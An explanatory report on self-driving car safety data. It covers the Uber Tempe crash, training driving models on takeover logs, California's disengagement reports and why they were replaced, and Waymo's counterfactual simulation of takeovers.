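# Autonomous driving safety: using disengagement reports and crash costs to train and evaluate driving systems

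## What takeovers and crashes record, and why the feedback is costly

Autonomous driving safety concerns how often self-driving cars fail, how serious the failures are, and how the companies that build the cars can make failures rarer. Much of the evidence comes from takeovers and crashes on public roads. In a takeover, a human who has been watching the car takes control from the driving system, the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates. Takeovers are one type of disengagement, a term that covers every switch out of autonomous mode, including those the system starts itself. Companies record takeovers and crashes in detail, and use the records to train the driving system and judge how safe it is.

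### Levels of automation and the operating domain

The meaning of a takeover depends on the human's role in the car. Engineers classify driving systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers and brakes, but a human must be alert and ready to take over at all times. General Motors and Ford sell such systems to the public. At Level 3, the human may stop watching under specified conditions but must stay in the driver's seat and respond to takeover requests. A Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision, also under certain conditions. A Level 5 system would do so under any conditions, but no car has one yet.

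Those conditions are the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. Any failure rate holds only within that domain. A car that drives only on dry streets at 25 mph may have no recorded failures, but that is little evidence of how safely it would drive on a motorway in the rain.

In California, where much of the testing happens, the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a company to test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles. Under the legal text, *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, the test driver sits in the driver's seat and is expected to monitor the road and take control immediately if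 necessary. A driverless car has only a remote assistant, who may send it advice or a new goal but does not steer or brake, so driverless service produces crashes and calls for help but no takeovers by a test driver.

Driverless services now drive more miles than test programs do. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its remote staff helped a car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless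 miles across all its cities through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. By September the service had reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

### One supervised test drive

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed one test drive almost second by second because it ended in a death. The public report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

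On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber's self-driving unit set out on an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona. Uber had limited the operating domain to roads it had already mapped, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software prevented the system from engaging off the route, but the human operator had to watch for bad weather herself.

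She was alone in the car. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had ridden beside the driver to spot abnormal behaviour, call out road signs and talk to the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Companies in the industry usually used pairs at the time; Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes a co-pilot with a laptop who monitored the computers and annotated the drive.

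The car carried a roof-mounted lidar (a laser rangefinder that scans in all directions), eight radars and eleven cameras. It logged its speed, each object it detected, the class it assigned to the object, the path it predicted and the action it planned. Separate dash cameras filmed the road and the driver.

About nineteen and a half minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, tagged the event on the dashboard tablet, and switched the system back on ten seconds after taking over. If she had started the disengagement herself, by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob, the tablet would have shown two icons for ten seconds. "Critical" was for a potentially hazardous situation, and "Autonomy" was for a harmless one in which the system had usually done something odd.

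Then the car approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down towards her phone. The driver turned the wheel, disengaging the system, 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed the woman. The last twenty minutes of the log therefore contain two takeovers, one routine and one far too late, and simply counting takeovers weights them equally.

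On an ordinary evening, the log would have gone back to Uber. Its drivers met a manager for 10 to 15 minutes after each shift, and the company regularly reviewed stretches of video as part of development. Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang (2020), three students who built a logging app for the chip company Nvidia, describe this step in more detail in *Developing IncidentUIdroid*. When Nvidia's software detected that the driver had taken control, it sent a survey to a screen in the car. Someone on board entered the cause, the car's position and how uncomfortable the back-and-forth and sideways motion had been. The car could not return to autonomous mode until the survey was submitted. The answers were added to the driving log, which Nvidia used to assess and improve the software's perception, mapping and planning. The listed causes included "End of drive", so many of these takeovers had nothing to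 do with danger.

### How a driving model learns

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human driving. Each training example pairs sensor data from one moment with what the human did next. The model proposes a path, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the distance between that path and the human's. Most current models that go straight from sensor data to a driving plan are first trained this way, according to *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026). *Apollo World* (2026), which trains driving models in simulation, notes that objectives of this kind do not directly penalise collisions. For example, a path half a metre to the left of the human's may earn the same error whether that space is empty or occupied by a cyclist.

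Reinforcement learning trains a driving model by trial and error. The model drives, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a very simple reward function. Any drive with a collision scores −1, however far the model got. Otherwise, the score is the distance covered as a fraction of what a human expert covered, up to 1, so a cautious drive that gets 80% as far as the expert scores 0.8. The model has to crash to learn from the penalty, which *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) calls an insurmountable barrier on real roads, so researchers let it crash in simulation.

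Developers can use takeover logs with either method. The human's correction is a new example for the model to imitate, and the model can retry the scene in simulation.

### Training signal and evaluation data

A record can be used to train the model or, in evaluation, to help estimate how often it fails. The same event may serve both purposes, but the requirements differ, and many records are suitable for only one.

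Suppose a fleet drives a million supervised miles and the supervisors take over 500 times. The engineers keep the 500 clips, discard the uneventful driving, and train the model until it handles 450 of the clips in simulation. The clips have worked as a training signal, but this result doesn't mean that failures are now ten times rarer. The model has practised on these exact scenes, so its score on them overstates how well it drives, and the new version may fail in places where the old one drove well. To estimate the new failure rate, the company has to count failures over fresh miles, including uneventful ones. By contrast, a spreadsheet with the single line "500 takeovers, 1,000,000 miles" gives a rate of one takeover per 2,000 miles but contains nothing that a model could learn from.

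*Improving While Deployed* (2026) retrained a driving model on takeover logs and raised its success rate in simulated tests of five categories of hard scenario from 70.87% to 81.60%. This is a substantial gain, but the number of failures per mile it would prevent depends on how often such scenarios occur, which has to be measured separately.

Crash records can lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS points out that US companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. For 2021 to 2024, its researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Even without mileage, an engineer could have learned a great deal from any one of the other companies' crashes.

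### Why the feedback is costly

Supervised test miles are expensive because companies must pay people to watch the cars. At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe site employed 254 vehicle operators and 17 managers for 40 test cars, and each operator received three weeks of training. The driver in the crash averaged roughly 19 mph on the loop, based on NTSB figures showing that she completed it 73 times in 18% of her 234 driving hours. At that speed, a million miles takes roughly 52,000 hours at the wheel, or 26 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Adding a co-pilot doubles the hours of work. Companies cannot easily save money by lengthening shifts, because watching a car drive itself is tiring. Axios reported that they usually limited a turn in the driver's seat to about two hours.

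Driver assistance is a cheaper source of takeover data because the car's owner supervises the system for free. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) draws on 6,206 takeovers from everyday driving. But these drivers have no professional training, and many trust the system too much.

Collecting this feedback also endangers people who never agreed to take part in a test. They include the woman in Tempe and the people in other vehicles that ran into Uber's test cars. Such collisions made up 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode over the preceding year and a half, though this count doesn't show who was to blame. Part of the risk came from a design choice. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking.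 Uber relied on the driver to act, but the system did not alert her.

Developers learn more from a failure the further it runs. A supervisor who grabs the wheel at the first doubt keeps everyone safe but never finds out whether the system would have coped. Argo AI, which was developing self-driving technology for Ford, settled this trade-off with a "no heroes" policy. Its president, Peter Rander, told Axios that the company wanted the car to "experience life", but that bad things would happen if drivers let it get too close.

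Third, when a system improves enough to fail half as often, the company must drive twice as far to see the next failure. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles, taken from California's 2021 reports. At the Tempe pace, that is some 2,600 hours of supervision, more than a year of one person's work, for a single record that may turn out to be trivial. A system as safe as a human driver would cause about one death per 100 million miles, or one in 2,600 working years. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which makes around 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. Human drivers would be expected to have about 0.006 fatal crashes over that distance, so the lack of an earlier fatal crash on the route was almost no evidence that the system was as safe as they are.

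The rarity of dangerous events also makes training noisier. At each step, the training program averages the corrections suggested by a batch of examples. Liu and Feng consider the case where only a small share ρ of the examples, the dangerous ones, carries any useful correction, while the rest average out to zero but still add noise. If the noise is equally strong in both groups, averaging over all the examples gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the dangerous examples alone. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large, and adding more ordinary driving does little to help.

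One remedy is to train only on dangerous events, but Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone may not be enough. Training also needs near misses, in which the car got into trouble and escaped, so that behaviour that is penalised can be compared with behaviour that avoids the penalty. Takeovers are much more common than crashes, but they are hard to use as near misses because the driving system stops driving when the human takes the wheel, and the log doesn't record whether a crash would have followed.

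## Reporting disengagements, and why California stopped requiring it

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports every year. In early 2020 Claims Journal, an insurance trade magazine, called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Journalists and campaigners therefore used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement (autonomous miles divided by disengagements), although the DMV had warned them not to.

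### What the old rule counted

The legal definition of a disengagement, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only some switches out of autonomous mode. A company testing with a supervisor had to report a switch if the technology had failed or if the supervisor had to take immediate manual control for the car to operate safely. For driverless test cars, it had to report any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. It did not have to report a supervisor taking the wheel to park the car at the end of a shift.

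The word "requires" is hard to apply because supervisors take over before they are sure they need to. Companies typically tell them to disengage if they have any doubts, according to the robotics site Robohub, and what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and companies. The company then had to decide whether safety had required the takeover, and the rule gave no test for this. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote of the 2023 reports that each company was left to decide what counted as a disengagement.

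Some companies replay takeovers in simulation to see what would have happened without them, and the old regulation did not specify whether companies could leave out takeovers that proved harmless in simulation. When the DMV redrafted the section in 2025, it added that companies must report disengagements regardless of the simulation results, apparently to close this gap.

Companies filed the report on form OL 311R by 1 January each year, covering the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, who or what started it, and the cause in plain language. They gave mileage only as a monthly total for each car. Because these totals weren't broken down by road type, nobody outside a company can calculate its disengagement rate on city streets.

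The rule did not require companies to report the software version or how dangerous the situation was. The reports were also old when they appeared. The DMV announced the last set on 20 February 2026, almost fifteen months after the earliest events in it, and a company may replace its software several times in that period.

### The last reports

The last set of disengagement reports covers the roughly 9 million test miles driven in the year to 30 November 2025. The previous year's total was a little over 4 million, and 20 companies with permits did no testing on public roads, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*. The following figures, for years ending in November, come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog based on the DMV's data.

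| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements. The group misread this average as showing that the cars could not drive 700 miles without human help. Some stretches were longer than the average, and if disengagements came at random at a steady rate, about a third would have exceeded 700 miles.

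Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's, but it is based on only 20 disengagements. Again assuming that disengagements occur randomly at a steady rate, 20 in 1.2 million miles are compatible with a true average of between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement.

Chance cannot explain Nuro's result, since its disengagements more than doubled while its mileage fell by a quarter. The company was preparing a robotaxi service in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Its miles per disengagement could have fallen because of worse software, busier streets, a different car, or an instruction to supervisors to take over sooner. The annual totals don't show which, so finding out would require reading the 244 descriptions, and even those might not mention a change in instructions.

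Waymo's average miles per disengagement rose from 5,596 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018, according to The Robot Report, and to 13,219 in 2019. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,945 for 2020. The 2025 figure was about a third lower, at 19,234. Yet Waymo had grown from a small service in early 2020, with around 1,500 paying users near Phoenix and usually a safety driver in the car, to driverless cars in 14 cities by 2026.

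The reporting rule probably explains part of this. The California DMV did not require disengagement reports for commercial service, so once Waymo's cars could serve a neighbourhood without a supervisor, the miles they drove there for paying passengers no longer counted toward the average. The remaining test miles were more likely to involve new places and unproven software. A company can therefore improve its driving and still report a worse rate. Waymo's 3.3 million test miles in 2025 were about a tenth of what its cars drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

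### What changes the rate besides the driving

Apple's figures show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. In the 2018 reports, Apple averaged about one mile per disengagement, which Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called "absolutely ridiculous". Apple wrote to the DMV in 2018 and narrowed what it reported. Claims Journal reported that Apple averaged 118 miles per disengagement in 2019, but also drove far fewer test miles that year.

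The new definition alone could account for the whole change, but the published averages do not show how much it contributed. A company that stops counting 117 of every 118 disengagements can go from 1 mile per disengagement to 118 without changing its cars. Apple's 2018 figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing its cars with Waymo's, because Apple reported every switch out of autonomous mode while other companies reported only selected ones.

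Disengagement rates also depend on the route. Claims Journal notes that supervisors typically intervene less on highways and in less populated areas. Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving company, did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in the suburbs or on freeways.

Suppose a system needs one takeover per 1,000 miles on city streets and one per 20,000 on freeways. In its first year, the company drives 80,000 miles on streets and 20,000 on freeways, and reports 80 + 1 = 81 disengagements, or one per 1,235 miles. The next year it drives 20,000 miles on streets and 80,000 on freeways, and reports 20 + 4 = 24, or one per 4,167 miles. The miles per disengagement have more than tripled with no change in the system. If the system had needed takeovers twice as often on both kinds of road in the second year, the company would have reported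 48 disengagements, or one per 2,083 miles, which would still have looked like a 69% improvement over the first year.

Mixing software versions has a similar effect. A company might drive 90,000 miles with a mature version that needs a takeover every 3,000 miles, and 10,000 miles with an experimental version that needs one every 100 miles. It would report 30 + 100 = 130 disengagements, or one per 769 miles. If it drove all 100,000 miles with the mature version instead, it would report one per 3,000 miles. But the experiment may have been its most useful testing of the year, since it exposed 100 problems with the new version.

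Miles per disengagement is especially unreliable for very small samples. Tesla held a testing permit in 2019 but reported only one autonomous trip, 12 miles around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. Its miles per disengagement were therefore infinite, but a car that needed a takeover every 4 miles on average would complete such a trip without one about 5% of the time. The reports exclude systems below Level 3, so they do not cover supervised driving by Tesla's customers.

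### Incentives to distort the count

A company can improve its ranking without making its cars safer. It can drive on easier roads, test its experimental software in another state, or define disengagements more narrowly. It can also make supervisors reluctant to take over, which is the most dangerous option.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving team before he ran the driving-software company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagement rate created an "odd incentive", because the people in the cars would feel the pressure and hesitate to take over. That hesitation can be fatal. In the Tempe crash, 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact, so a supervisor who waited two seconds to protect the company's average would have lost more than a third of the available time. Under its "no heroes" policy, Argo AI asked its supervisors to take over without hesitating.

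By 2020 the leading companies were openly criticising the metric. Waymo said it gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities, and Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. Both companies had an interest in no longer having to publish an unflattering number, although they topped the ranking at the time. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some objections were valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The rule already required those explanations, so the companies could have made the data more useful themselves.

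### Four mismatches between the data and the claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, that data collected for monitoring or legal compliance can be accurate and still be unsuitable for comparing systems. They describe four mismatches, all of which apply to disengagement reports.

Disengagement reports count how often somebody or something switched the driving system off, but people want to know how safely the car drives. This is a *construct mismatch*, a gap between what the reports count and what people want to measure. A cautious supervisor in a safe car can produce more disengagements than a careless supervisor in an unsafe one.

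An *exposure mismatch* is a difference in the number of opportunities for an event to occur. Disengagement reports include mileage, which makes them more informative than crash counts alone, but a mile through a busy junction offers many more opportunities for trouble than a mile of empty freeway.

A *domain mismatch* occurs when a claim extends beyond the conditions in which the data were collected. Cruise's average came from San Francisco, so it could not show how the same cars would perform in the suburbs or in another state.

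Finally, a *capture and governance mismatch* arises because the company being evaluated produces the evidence. It chooses the supervisors, writes their instructions, decides which takeovers qualify and describes the causes. It is also often the only party with the logs that could settle a dispute. Lin and colleagues ask for openness about definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible. They do not conclude that outsiders should ignore company data, since excluding the company would often make a serious evaluation impossible.

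Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator writes down the assumptions behind a claim before looking at the data. For example, an evaluator who wanted to show that Zoox needs fewer safety-critical takeovers than Waymo in San Francisco would have to define such a takeover, apply the definition to both companies, match the streets, hours and weather, and state who had checked the logs. Form OL 311R does not provide enough information to do this.

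The position paper estimates no rates, so it does not show how large the distortions are in practice. Apple's hundredfold change suggests that they can be larger than most real differences between companies. The paper also acknowledges that such data is valuable for finding and fixing failures, and a cluster of disengagements at one junction is worth investigating however the company defines them.

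### Who asked for the change

The DMV at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. In October 2024 SFMTA (2024), San Francisco's transport agency, welcomed a draft that made the reports monthly instead of annual and extended reporting to commercial services. The proposal the DMV opened for comment in April 2025 still included monthly disengagement reports, alongside reports on system failures, immobilisations and hard braking, according to the legal news site Mondaq. It would also have added the software version, the coordinates and a standard list of causes to the form, filling some of its worst gaps.

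The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting. Companies argued that many disengagements happen for discretionary or routine reasons, and that other measures are more directly connected with safety. The DMV accepted these comments. Its revised text of December 2025 dropped the disengagement report, as Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported. The final rules took effect on 28 April 2026.

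The DMV's explanation does not quite match the rule it repealed. The department writes that the former section required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but that section covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The description fits the 2025 draft much better, which would have counted any deactivation the supervisor thought appropriate. However, companies applied the old text so differently that the published totals probably contained many routine events, so the DMV had good reason to want a cleaner measure. It could have enforced a single definition, but it chose a measure that the industry had proposed.

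### What companies report now

Five kinds of report replace the annual form. The schedule below comes from the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it.

| Report | Testing with a supervisor | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, mid-month | None | Quarterly, Level 3 cars only |
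| Immobilisations | None | Monthly, mid-month | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly, by the 30th | Monthly, by the 30th | None |
| Miles travelled | Monthly, mid-month | Monthly, mid-month | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within 5 days, with updates and a monthly report | Same | Same |

"Mid-month" means the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. Quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. Crash reporting, which follows the federal Standing General Order, began immediately. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

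A system failure report gives the time, the coordinates and the cause in plain language. An immobilisation report records how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several cars stuck together. Like the old rule, the new one does not require the software version, and companies still do not break down their mileage by type of road.

A braking event counts if the driving system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV added this road restriction, which excludes many residential streets, because it feared that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public.

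The new rules extend regular reporting to commercial driverless services, which the old disengagement reports did not cover. They also break the historical series, because the last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, almost nine months before monthly reporting began, and the old and new figures measure different things.

At least two rounds of monthly reports were due by early December 2026. The new sections set deadlines for companies to submit their data, but contain no requirement or deadline for the DMV to publish it.

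### Is a bad decision a system failure?

The new measure depends on how the California DMV's *Express Terms*, the last draft before adoption, defines a system failure. The draft defines it as a "malfunction" in the driving system or another part of the car that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes times when the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A company must report each time a supervisor took over in response to such a failure, whatever its simulations predict.

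A dead sensor clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a bad decision does, such as turning left in front of an oncoming van when every component is working.

A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The sensors detected the van, the software ran as written, and the system could have continued driving afterwards, so nothing prevented it from driving on a sustained basis. Another part of the same regulations supports this reading. A company that applies for a driverless permit must describe its evidence on "functional safety" and, separately, on "safety of the intended function". In engineering, functional safety covers hazards that come from malfunctions, while safety of the intended function covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. If "malfunction" has its usual engineering meaning, a bad left turn belongs to the second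 group and is not a system failure.

The opposite argument is that a system that turns in front of vans is not driving "reliably". Its performance is also arguably degraded. The report's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, so the DMV probably cares about more than broken parts. The department also says it wants data on "actual performance issues".

The narrower reading fits the wording better, and companies have a reason to prefer it. A company that wants to change the main terms of its driverless permit, such as the area it covers, must submit the previous year's system failures with its application, so it benefits from a short list. Unless the DMV clarifies which reading applies, two companies with identical takeovers could report very different numbers of failures, which was also the main problem with disengagement reports.

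In the Tempe crash, Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian and delayed braking by design. If the software had done the same in California, but the supervisor had looked up and stopped the car in time, the old rule would have required a report because the takeover was necessary for safety. Under the new rule, Uber could have argued that it did not have to report the takeover because its system had worked as designed.

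### One week of takeovers under both rules

Consider an invented test fleet that drives 6,000 miles in a week, with ten takeovers.

| | What happened | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supervisor parks the car at the end of a shift | No | No |
| 2 | The supervisor takes over at a point the engineers chose in advance | No | No |
| 3 | The lidar stops sending data and the system hands over control | Yes | Yes |
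| 4 | The system loses its position on the map and hands over control | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | The brakes respond weakly and the supervisor stops the car | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The car begins a left turn in front of an oncoming van | Yes | Unclear |
| 7 | The car does not slow for a pedestrian on a crossing | Yes | Unclear |
| 8 | The car misreads traffic cones and heads into a closed lane | Yes | Unclear |
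| 9 | Another driver runs a red light and the supervisor brakes before the car can react | Company decides | No |
| 10 | The supervisor feels uneasy as the car passes a cyclist | Company decides | No |

Counting every takeover gives a rate of one per 600 miles. Under the old rule, the company would report six to eight takeovers, or one per 750 to 1,000 miles. Under the new rule, it would report six (one per 1,000 miles) if bad decisions count as failures and three (one per 2,000 miles) if they don't. The same week of driving can therefore produce rates that differ more than threefold.

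The new rule handles takeovers 9 and 10 better. A purely precautionary takeover no longer counts against the company, so the company has no reason to discourage a nervous supervisor from acting early. This removes some of the pressure that Urmson described.

Takeovers 6, 7 and 8 are among the most dangerous events of the week and the most informative about how well the car drives, yet on the narrower reading the company reports none of them as a system failure. The other reports would not include them either. There was no crash to report, and immobilisation reports apply only to driverless cars. Braking reports cover only braking by the driving system, so they would omit these takeovers if the supervisor braked. The DMV can ask a company about any incident it hears of, but its regular data on these three would show only the miles driven.

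## Working out whether a takeover prevented a crash

If a supervisor takes over when a car turns left in front of an oncoming van, the takeover may not have prevented a crash, because the van's driver might have braked in time. To learn how often its system would crash unsupervised, a company has to estimate what would have happened without each takeover. The main method is counterfactual simulation, in which engineers replay the situation on a computer and leave the driving system in control.

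Engineers often measure how close a car was to hitting something by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. This measure assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so a falling value does not show that a crash was unavoidable, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* points out. For example, a car 20 metres behind a slower van and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left, but ordinary braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would just avoid the van. Whether the takeover prevented a crash depends on whether the system would have braked, and engineers have to run the software to find out.

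### Replaying a takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in detail. Waymo loads the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover into a simulator, along with its sensor recordings. The driving software then runs from that point, and the simulator calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds without the takeover.

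To work out whether a takeover prevented a crash, Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. Engineers also replay old takeovers with new software to compare versions, but the new version may already have been trained on those takeovers.

Next, the engineers check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. If not, they count no contact. Even an overlap might not have meant a crash, because the other people were reacting to what the supervisor did. In Waymo's example, a car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The supervisor sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing under the software's control, and the car behind hits it because its driver had no reason to brake in the recorded drive.

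In these cases Waymo replaces the other driver's recorded path with a simulated one. Its model assumes that people act on their expectations until something violates them, then brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated separate models for groups such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, using crashes and near-crashes from everyday driving. After simulating the new path, the engineers check for contact again.

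If the simulation still shows contact, analysts estimate its severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle. Waymo uses four severity classes from the engineering standard ISO 26262, from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). The simulation covers only the first impact, so it would miss a later one, such as a truck hitting the car after it is pushed into the truck's path. A later impact was worse than the first in about 1% of police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, but in 5% of the fatal ones.

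A company can also rerun whole recorded drives in simulation, with no takeover involved. Rerunning whole drives is faster and easier to scale up, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), but simulating only the seconds after a takeover is more credible because the software actually drove the car up to that point. Waymo uses both methods.

### Google's 2015 report and Waymo's 2020 study

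Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, included replay results in its 2015 disengagement report to the California DMV. The company reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles of autonomous driving between September 2014 and November 2015. Of these, 272 were failures of the technology and 69 were takeovers that it considered necessary for safety. In the replays, 13 of the 69 ended in contact with another object. Google still reported the other 56 because the software had done something that could have caused a contact in slightly different circumstances.

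Google reported one disengagement per 1,244 miles, but only one predicted contact per 32,641 miles. Supervisors had taken over many thousands of times, but Google left out the takeovers it judged irrelevant to safety.

Waymo's 2020 study was larger and disclosed more about individual events. It covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained supervisors around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Waymo listed every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. There were 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements led to contact only when replayed in simulation. In two of the real contacts, the supervisor had disengaged before the impact, and the replay predicted a somewhat harder impact. Waymo counted these two as simulated, which gives 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

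| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Real contacts occurred once per 308,000 miles. Including simulated contacts raises the rate to one per 131,000 miles, so an ordinary crash record would omit more than half of all contacts. Contacts at junctions appear almost entirely in the simulations, because a supervisor can brake for a car that pulls out but can do little about being hit from behind.

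None of the 47 contacts reached S2 or S3. In eight, an airbag went off, or would have been expected to, in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. Waymo stresses that nearly all 47 involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. However, in four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo car slowed for a right turn and the software turned it into another car that was trying to pass on the right. Human supervisors had avoided all four of these collisions, regardless of who was to blame.

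More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Since 27 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. That rate is far higher than the one Waymo reported in California that year, probably mainly because the Arizona study counted every switch out of autonomous mode.

### How other people would have reacted

The study's only head-on contact shows how much a simulated result can depend on one assumption about the other driver. Late at night, another car came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would have stayed on the same path. This assumption is plausible and makes Waymo's own system look worse, but if Waymo had simulated an alert driver, there might have been no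 contact.

Whether a takeover prevented a crash can also depend on a half-second difference in another driver's reaction time. Suppose that, without the takeover, the driving system brakes from 15 metres per second (34 mph) to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, and a car 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes equally hard. If the driver behind reacts after one second, their car stops with 5 metres to spare. If they react after 1.5 seconds, it hits the stationary car at about 12 mph.

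*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in simulations of remotely driven cars that brake to a standstill when they lose their connection. With moderate braking, the car behind hit them in 19.12% of cases when its driver took 2 seconds to react and in 37.44% when the driver took 2.5 seconds. The researchers selected the scenarios, so these figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, but they show that an extra half second of reaction time can roughly double the collision rate.

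Assuming too large a following distance can hide the risk of a crash entirely. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car braking in front of another, using a standard model of how people follow the car ahead. The model's default settings produced no collisions because the simulated drivers kept such large gaps. The researchers then switched to a range of drivers from timid to aggressive, with gaps as short as those in real traffic.

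For its 2020 results, Waymo gave each simulated person one fixed response to a given situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause errors in both directions. Some simulated contacts might not have happened, and some apparently harmless takeovers might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. The second error is harder to detect because the procedure uses the reaction models only when the first check finds an overlap. The models can therefore remove a contact from the count, but they are never applied to a replay that passes the first check.

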